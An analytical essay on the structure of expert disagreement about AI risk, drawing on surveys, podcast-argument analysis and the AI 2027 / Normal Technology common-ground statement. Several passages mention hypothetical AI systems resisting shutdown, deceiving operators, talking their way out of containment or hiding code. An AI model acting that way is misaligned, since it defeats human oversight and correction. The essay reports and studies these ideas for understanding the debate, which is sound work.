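Take three claims about advanced AI systems: that they will pursue goals of their own (G), that they will resist being switched off (A), and that they will deceive their makers (B). Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.7 with G. If the disagreement is concentrated in G, people's views on A and B are connected only through G, so the correlation between A and B should be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Among people who gave the same answer about G, it should be zero. The correlation that remains after holding a third answer fixed is the partial correlation:

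partial r = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

If the beliefs are bundled, A and B also support each other directly, so their correlation should be higher than 0.49. If that correlation is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.41. If the disagreement is diffuse, all three correlations should be weak.

Factor analysis handles many questions at once. It treats each answer as partly the product of a hidden common factor and partly specific to the question, then estimates how strongly each answer depends on the factor. If nine questions all correlate with one another at 0.5, a single dimension can summarise 56% of the variation in the answers. That falls to 20% if the correlations are 0.1, and to 11% if they are zero.

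| Structure | Correlation between A and B | Same correlation among people who agree about G | What factor analysis should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in G | Moderate (0.49 here) | Zero | One factor that nearly coincides with G |
| Diffuse | Weak | Weak | No dominant factor |
| Bundled | Strong (0.7 here) | Still clear (0.41 here) | One strong factor that no single question captures |

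A concentrated disagreement can easily look bundled. If a questionnaire leaves out the crux, factor analysis will find a strong factor that matches none of the questions. Imprecise answers have a similar effect. Suppose G is the crux, but people's answers about G on a five-point scale correlate at only 0.8 with what they actually think. Controlling for those answers still leaves a correlation of 0.26 between A and B. A partial correlation that disappears is therefore good evidence for a crux, but one that remains is only weak evidence against it.

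### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field wrote the statements by having a language model extract the objections to AI safety from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts, then rewording the top nine.

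Field then drew a correlation network, a diagram in which each dot is a statement and a line joins two statements if their answers had a statistically significant correlation (r) of at least 0.25. Thicker lines show stronger correlations.

Two clusters of views appeared. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool," people who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. They also wanted AGI sooner. On the second view, "AI as uncontrollable agent," sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

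The two clusters could well be opposite ends of one dimension, which would fit a bundled disagreement, but the survey is weak evidence for that. Field reports no partial correlations or factor analysis. The diagram shows only five of the nine statements, which Field picked because they had the strongest correlations, and a diagram made that way will tend to show clusters whatever the underlying structure is. One of the omitted statements, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake, had little correlation with the rest, so at least one belief about AI doesn't belong to either cluster.

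The cutoff is also low enough for a diffuse disagreement to pass it. Two of the five statements, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, nearly state the conclusion of the whole dispute. If a person's conclusion were the sum of ten independent and equally important considerations, each would have a correlation of 0.32 with the conclusion and zero with the others. Lines from the other statements to these two would therefore appear under any of the three structures.

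The links between the other three statements are more informative. But the statement that AIs will be tools with no drives of their own contradicts the statement that they will develop drives, so people who understand the questions should give opposite answers to those two. The most useful link is between the belief that AIs will be tools and the belief that people can always turn them off, because someone could easily hold one without the other. That link suggests that the two beliefs have a common source, which could be either a crux about goals or a wider outlook.

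Some of the correlation comes from who responded. The published averages for AI safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Those seven differed sharply from everyone else on several statements. A rough calculation suggests that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between thinking the risks are overstated and thinking we can always turn AIs off, even if there were no correlation within either group.

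The averages also show which beliefs separate safety researchers from academics, who made up about two thirds of the sample.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
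| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |

The two groups differ least in the first two rows, which suggests that their main disagreement is not about whether AI will have goals. They are much further apart on whether people could stop an AI that misbehaved and on how soon AGI might come. Similarly, in the forecasts about power-seeking AI discussed earlier, the groups differed less over whether it would happen than over how dangerous it would be. But seven people is a very small sample, and the gap on self-preservation drives could be due to chance.

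### Familiarity with the arguments

Respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms. Scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was about as unfamiliar as instrumental convergence. Only 23% said they knew it well or fairly well. All respondents had some familiarity with machine learning algorithms, but the most concerned knew slightly less than others about machine learning in practice.

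Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come mostly from unfamiliarity, which would make the disagreement concentrated and easy to resolve, but the two were only weakly related. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity predicts about 5% of the variation in that belief. Nearly three in ten of those who knew the concept still expected AIs to be mere tools.

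Field also ran an experiment. Each respondent read one of four texts, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the nine statements again. Their answers barely changed. Field reads this as a sign of robust worldviews, but the same result would be expected if the disagreement were spread over many considerations, because conceding one out of ten changes little. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

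### More than one dimension

Answers to the largest survey do not fit well on a single scale from optimist to pessimist. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. Many who gave a high probability to bad outcomes also gave a high probability to good ones, even though a higher number for one outcome left less for the others, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

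This suggests that beliefs vary along at least two dimensions, how much AI will change the world and whether the change will be good. Someone who gives 30% to each extreme has hopes and fears that balance out, but is still closer to a typical pessimist than to a person who expects AI to make little difference. Field's statements would probably have missed this, since none of them mentions benefits. It is hard to go further with the survey by Grace and colleagues. To keep it short, they gave each person only some of the questions, so most pairs of beliefs can't be compared in the same people.

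The interviews that Field drew on give some evidence about the direction of the link between beliefs, which a correlation can't. According to the *AI Risk Discussions* website, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the transcripts. Interviewees who accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do what their designers intended were quite likely to expect AGI some day. The reverse held less strongly, since many people who expected AGI rejected the argument.

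We would expect this pattern if belief in AGI were nearly necessary for worry but not sufficient. That belief is a crux for pessimists, who might stop worrying if they gave it up, but not for the many optimists who already hold it. The evidence is rough because one person did most of the labelling of the transcripts, and the interviewer skipped some questions when people seemed uninterested or had already rejected the premise.

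A third source, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, measures how much of a disagreement comes from one belief. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters) and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

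The variance in the experts' forecasts of economic growth came partly from different expectations about the speed of AI progress and partly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second source, which corresponds to the conditional part of a gap in risk estimates, accounted for more of the variance. The tournament's figures on extinction also suggested that the conditional part was larger.

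### Root disagreements in podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, takes a different approach, looking for the places where opposed arguments contradict each other. The current version dates from September 2026. Its material is the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which a computer scientist interviews researchers and entrepreneurs, usually for two or three hours. The analysis went as follows:

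1. The researchers collected transcripts of episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they couldn't get. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. The models broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises that the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated.
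3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and attitude. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral.
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, and asked whether one speaker could hold both. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 were incompatible.
5. In each incompatible pair, they looked for divergences, meaning conflicting claims about the same proposition.
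6. They asked whether each divergence would dissolve if the speakers resolved another one. If it wouldn't, they counted it as a root divergence.

At each stage, two models worked separately and a third made the final decision. Two doctoral students compared 200 extracted arguments with 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. That is reassuring about step 2, but the students took the summaries as given and did not check the pairing or the test for roots. For those steps, readers have to rely on how often the models agreed.

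The models found 19,499 divergences on existential risk. Of these, 12,761 were roots, about 1.7 for each pair in which the models found any divergence. The table compares the types of root with the types of premise that speakers used, averaged over pairs.

| Type of claim | Share of root divergences | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
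| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the rest. Speakers mostly cited facts but seldom disagreed about them. Two thirds of the roots concerned what will happen or what causes what. Values played a small part. The method can detect value disputes, since about a third of divergences in the podcast's arguments about AI companions were over values, although that sample was too small for a firm comparison.

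The scheme has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, so it has to record them as disputes about facts, definitions or values. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. It matters here because different standards of evidence are a large part of what people mean by a clash of worldviews. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. Yudkowsky argued in his episode that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or talk its way out of containment. Someone who accepts Andreessen's standard may not think Yudkowsky's claim deserves a probability at all.

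### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The paper's main example pairs LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, with Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven divergences between them and traced these to three roots:

- **Gradual arrival.** LeCun expects superintelligence to come through a series of slightly smarter systems, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent people.
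- **Good AIs against rogue ones.** LeCun thinks that many groups will build AI at once, and people can use the good systems against the bad. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second chance.
- **Lessons from history.** LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy thinks that mistakes people could recover from say little about a mistake they couldn't.

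The models classified the other four divergences as consequences of the disagreement about gradual arrival. In one of them, LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining the design over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

The reduction of seven conflicts to three is only weak support for the idea of concentrated disagreement. Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually and give up very little. He argues that safety would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, that verification never reaches certainty, and that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere. None of that depends on speed. In the models' output, this root is the question of whether AI's development is "gradual and manageable or inherently uncontrollable", which already includes most of the conclusion.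 If the two men settled that question, their other conflicts would disappear because they would have settled the whole dispute.

The other two roots may be one, since both set a claim by LeCun against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. Another analyst could reasonably count two or five roots here.

### Few roots per pair, but different ones

The average of 1.7 roots partly reflects how people talk on podcasts, so it is weaker evidence that disagreements have a few cruxes than it seems. The typical argument had five premises, and only 6% of conclusions were supported by more than one line of argument. A guest with ten independent reasons for optimism will probably mention only the two or three that are easiest to explain. The method also counts a divergence only when both speakers make claims about the same proposition, so it misses any premise that one speaker states and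 the other would reject but never discusses.

The argument for belief networks was that a few disagreements might produce most of the visible conflict. In these data, only 35% of the divergences were consequences of others. A typical pair had fewer than three divergences, so there was little to reduce to a smaller set, but the result doesn't support the idea that a few disagreements produce most of the others.

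The roots of disagreement also differ from pair to pair. When the researchers grouped the arguments by causal mechanism, they needed 38 mechanisms for the optimists and 32 for the pessimists. The most common, that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals with no place for humans, appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. Ten optimistic arguments held that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Pairing every optimistic argument in the collection with every pessimistic one would match these two mechanisms in about 1.5% of the pairs.

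The 12,761 pairs are not independent, though, because each conclusion appears in up to 106 of them, with the same premises each time. The researchers also see a broader pattern of disagreement, which they call design against emergence, over whether AI is an artifact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process that exceeds their foresight. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, and the similarity is some evidence for a common theme because the two methods are so different. But people chose the labels in both cases, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong sorted the mechanisms under broader questions by hand, using their own understanding of the debate.

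The theme is also too broad to work as a crux. An optimist who accepts that AI systems surprise their makers might still think that superintelligence is far off, or that good systems will restrain bad ones. That concession would rule out only some of the 38 optimistic mechanisms. The institute's study did find one question, about dangerous abilities, that was the best one for far more pairs of opponents than any other, though not for most pairs.

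Neither surveys nor transcripts directly show how one person's beliefs depend on one another. *Why They Disagree* covers only stated reasoning, which its researchers say may differ from the reasoning that produced an opinion. People on a popular podcast want to persuade an audience, and may choose a vivid argument over the one that convinced them.

Correlations have a different weakness, since two beliefs can be correlated even if neither depends on the other. For example, a safety fellowship might teach its students both that AIs will have drives and that nobody will be able to turn them off. The two beliefs would then be correlated in a survey, but a student who later changed their mind about drives might still doubt that anyone could turn AIs off.

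Conversely, if everyone in a survey shares a belief, it can't correlate with their other beliefs, even if each person's whole view rests on it. Finding out which beliefs depend on which requires changing one and seeing whether the others change too. Field's reading experiment had the right design for this, since people rated the same statements before and after reading. But a text would have to change one belief a lot for an effect on the others to show up, and none of the four texts did.

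## How far mapping cruxes can go

Nobody has yet run a study that changes one belief about AI risk and tracks what happens to the others, so anyone mapping the dispute has to choose a method before knowing how the dispute is structured. A method that works well for one structure can be nearly useless for another. But a map that never leads the two sides to agree may still help other people.

### Matching the method to the structure

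If the disagreement is concentrated, people should test the shared crux. A map is most useful here, because funders can see what to pay for and both sides can agree beforehand on what each result would mean. It can't make the test reliable, though. In the earlier example, two people give a claim C credences of 90% and 10%. They agree that the risk is 50% if C is true and 2% if it is false, so their risk estimates are 38.4 points apart. Suppose an experiment gives the right answer about C 80% of the time. If the result favours C, the pessimist's credence in C rises to 97% and the optimist's to 31%, and their risk estimates are still 31.9 points apart. A result against C also leaves them 31.9 points apart. They would need four independent experiments of this kind, all with the same result, to come within two points of each other. Even people with a perfect double crux should therefore plan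 a series of tests.

If the disagreement is diffuse, it makes more sense to rank the considerations by how much settling each one would narrow the gap relative to the time it takes, much as Lewis recommends for conversations. A question that would close 4% of the gap in a month would rank ahead of one that would close 10% in ten years. In the earlier example with ten equal considerations, settling five would reduce the factor between the two people's odds from 208 to 14, whichever side turned out to be right. A map can't offer a decisive test in this case, but it lets people track how many considerations they have settled.

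The debate over when AGI will arrive has recently looked a bit like this. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* goes through seven pieces of evidence that point in different directions, including signs that AI may be starting to build itself, a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI, and the continuing failure of AI systems to run a business well. But some people change their minds all at once. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. He changed his mind about how useful agents are, but we can't infer from this whether his view of the danger changed.

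If the disagreement is bundled, the two sides first have to translate each other's terms. Alexander does some of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he estimates the "diffusion gap", the time needed to release AGI, get it past regulators and train it for particular jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about the speed of diffusion, and they expect it to take decades. The two sides' views on it can now be compared, which was hard while one side talked about self-improvement and the other about hospitals.

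The two sides can compare the track records of their whole outlooks, since each can explain away any single result. If one outlook gives a 60% probability to the events that happen and the other gives 50%, each event favours the first by a factor of only 1.2. Ten independent events would favour it by a factor of about 6, and twenty by about 38. The two sides therefore need many questions on which their predictions differ, and such questions are hard to find in this dispute.

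### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, some members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November, lists eleven points that both teams accept. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the signatories from the *AI 2027* side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

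Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". The signatories use it to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do nearly everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that things will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

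This is close to what Sabien hoped double crux would produce, because both sides now accept the same if-then statement and disagree about whether the "if" will come true. But it's a crux for whether AI is a normal technology, and only indirectly for existential risk, because people might live safely alongside strong AGI, or a catastrophe might happen without it. It will also take years to resolve. When the statement came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, and all the signatories thought it would probably not arrive before 2029.

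The table shows some of the other points of agreement and what remains in dispute about each.

| What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI systems may outscore the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How far these scores reflect usefulness in real work |
| In 2029, AI systems may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or take much longer |
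| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other ways of controlling AI will still work on strong AGI |
| Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion in ability or stall for lack of real-world data |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |

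The prediction about benchmarks hardly helps anyone choose between the two views, because both teams think it may come true. High scores on some tests could even widen the disagreement. *AI 2027* treats results on RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on research engineering, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests measure what people take them to measure.

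A reader commenting on the statement asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if, by 2027, AI systems did 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while people still supplied the ideas that open up new approaches. The definition leaves this case open. The *AI 2027* team notes that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, so the two teams could agree on the if-then statement and still disagree about whether AI has stopped being normal.

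The signatories also agree on policy. They want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine their systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they oppose giving present systems control of things like nuclear weapons or data centres. The *AI 2027* team would consider handing important decisions to future systems if people had rigorously shown that those systems were safe.

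The two teams don't represent the whole dispute, since neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky signed the statement. But it is better evidence than most that opponents can find common ground without first settling who is right.

### Bystanders, researchers and policymakers

People map cruxes for at least four reasons: to bring opponents together, to help onlookers make up their minds, to decide what to research, and to find policies that both sides would accept. The results so far on bringing opponents together are poor. Answering the best question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

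That question could still be very useful to a bystander. Someone who trusts the institute's two groups equally would put the risk at about 12.5%, halfway between their estimates of 25% and 0.1%. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. If evaluators do find them, and the bystander treats the forecasts as a fair test of the two groups, she should trust the concerned group 25 times as much as the sceptics, and her estimate would rise to about 24%. If they don't, it would fall to about 11%. Being right about one evaluation is weaker evidence about extinction than this calculation assumes, so her estimate should change less. But even a tenth of the rise to 24% would be a bigger change than either group expects in its own estimate.

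*Why They Disagree* is written for the same audience. Koçak, Puranam and Truong aim for "understanding by observers rather than reconciliation among principals", and they point out that their method works for speakers who have never met. They argue that without a map, public opinion follows whatever happens to get attention.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, also works mainly for bystanders. It brings together people from AI companies, government and universities, and publishes accounts of where experts agree and disagree. Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* explains why one of its founders, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, thought this was necessary. *AI 2027* had projected superintelligence in as little as three years, while two well-qualified researchers at Epoch AI had just given an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman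 had worked in technology for 40 years and followed AI for much of every day, but he couldn't see how the two forecasts related. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he asked what people could look for to tell such forecasts apart. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in several efforts to find cruxes and indicators, and thank the institute for its work on them.

The evidence that this helps is still mostly praise from participants. Several spoke warmly of The Curve, a conference that one of the founders first ran in November 2024, and one published a list of things he had changed his mind about there. This evidence is open to the same objection as CFAR's workshop ratings, because people can enjoy a conversation without becoming better informed.

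A map of cruxes may help researchers most by recording what kind of disagreement each crux is. *Why They Disagree* suggests that evidence will gradually settle disputes about forecasts and that critical tests can narrow disputes about causes. Disputes about definitions need translation, and disputes about values need negotiation. In one of its examples, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. Economists can study those questions. Altman and Dalio also disagree about whether a change that is good on average is acceptable if it harms some people, which wage studies cannot answer.

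### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than common ground on beliefs. People can support the same policy even when their estimates of the risk differ widely. Suppose a rule requiring audits would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. That's a reduction of two percentage points for a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%, and 0.012 points for an optimist who puts it at 0.12%. If both think the rule is worth adopting for any reduction above 0.01 points, both will support it. Now suppose a moratorium on advanced AI would halve the risk, but both think it is worth adopting only for a reduction of at least one point. The pessimist would support it because the risk would fall by ten points, while the optimist would oppose it because the risk would fall by only 0.06.

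People with very different estimates of the risk can agree on cheap measures, but they still have to argue about the risk when considering expensive ones. Optimists may also support audits for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Pessimists can fairly object that the measures everyone accepts are too weak for the danger they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these measures will be very hard to achieve in practice, and that if people can't manage them, there is little hope for radical ones.

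Surveys and expert meetings show similar agreement. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers broadly support giving safety research higher priority, despite their very different views about extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting where participants gave widely varying dates for AGI. Several noted that expert forecasts had shortened over time, which the report cites as a reason to plan early. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends that governments aim to withstand and recover from shocks, because leading experts disagree so strongly about what is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience.

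The most ambitious attempt to get past the dispute is *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. The researchers want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people can live alongside it while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and if international security arrangements keep rival powers stable enough for anyone to build such a world. Each condition depends on the other. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper, was most struck by its claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

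An optimist and a pessimist can both want these things, as can two rival governments. But goals this general are easy to share because they leave the hard questions open. A pessimist may think that keeping meaningful control requires halting the most advanced AI, while an optimist may think that ordinary regulation is enough. Their disagreement would return as soon as they had to choose a strategy.

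*Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026) describes seven strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions. A moratorium, for instance, makes little sense if rival countries would ignore it. Whether they would is a crux for the policy, and two people could disagree about it while agreeing on how large the risk is. Chessen advises the United States to avoid committing itself too early or too late, to keep its options open. That is sensible if waiting does little harm, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will think that waiting also commits the country to a course.

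### What mapping costs

Looking for cruxes can distort the disagreement it is meant to describe. If a moderator asks two people for a crux, they will probably offer one, even if neither had thought of it before. An invented crux can then lead researchers to run a useless experiment. Defenders of the method reply that each person has to test a proposed crux by imagining it false and noticing whether their view changes. A study can also make it easy to reject a crux. The institute let participants answer that an event would leave their estimate unchanged, and many did. The test helps less when people are sincerely wrong about what would change their minds, and the only remedy is to see whether their views change once the answer is known.

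A map can also lock in one side's vocabulary. Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed for their conditional trees were worried about AI, so the questions largely reflect what worried people think is important. Even the joint statement has this problem, because it defines strong AGI by what a system can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think any notion of AGI depends on the system and its environment together. The signatories adopted the definition only for that document and recorded the objection next to it. That is a good solution when both sides help write the map, but if one side writes it alone, the other should probably draw its own so that people can compare the two.

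Mapping cruxes tends to miss reasons that are hard to put into words. In the podcast interviews in *Why They Disagree*, 76% of the conclusions rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgments and 40% of their definitions unstated, but only about 9% of their factual claims. The researchers used language models to fill the gaps, assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently. They answer the worry about missing values by arguing that the adversarial collaboration gave unstated values months to surface and still traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

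This is a reasonable defence, but a reconstructed premise is one the argument needed, and the speaker may not have believed it. Some reasons may not be premises. An engineer might distrust a system because it resembles others that failed on her, without being able to say how it resembles them. Mappers can't put that on a diagram, but they can ask her for a probability and score it later, which is how forecasting tournaments use judgment that people can't explain.

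### When to stop looking

Two people who disagree should usually look for a crux first, whatever the structure of their disagreement, because they can try it in an afternoon and finding one would help a lot. If they give a candidate the same credence, they should drop it, since settling it can't be expected to bring them closer. If they settle several candidates and neither person moves much, they should switch to ranking smaller considerations or working out what each means by the main terms.

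They should also stop looking for new cruxes when the likely gain is smaller than the noise in their own answers. In the institute's study, the concerned participants' typical answer to one question fell by 20 points when they spent longer on nearly the same question. Nobody could detect a crux expected to narrow a gap by one percentage point when answers shift that much. They would gain more from thinking better about the questions they already have than from searching for more.

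Sometimes people can agree on what to do without finding the crux of their disagreement. If two people would vote for the same audit rule whether or not AI systems learn to copy themselves, they can vote for it now and leave that question to the evaluators. Participants in the CSET workshop gave up on finding a near-term disagreement after two days, and four months later they and their colleagues published a list of points they agreed on.
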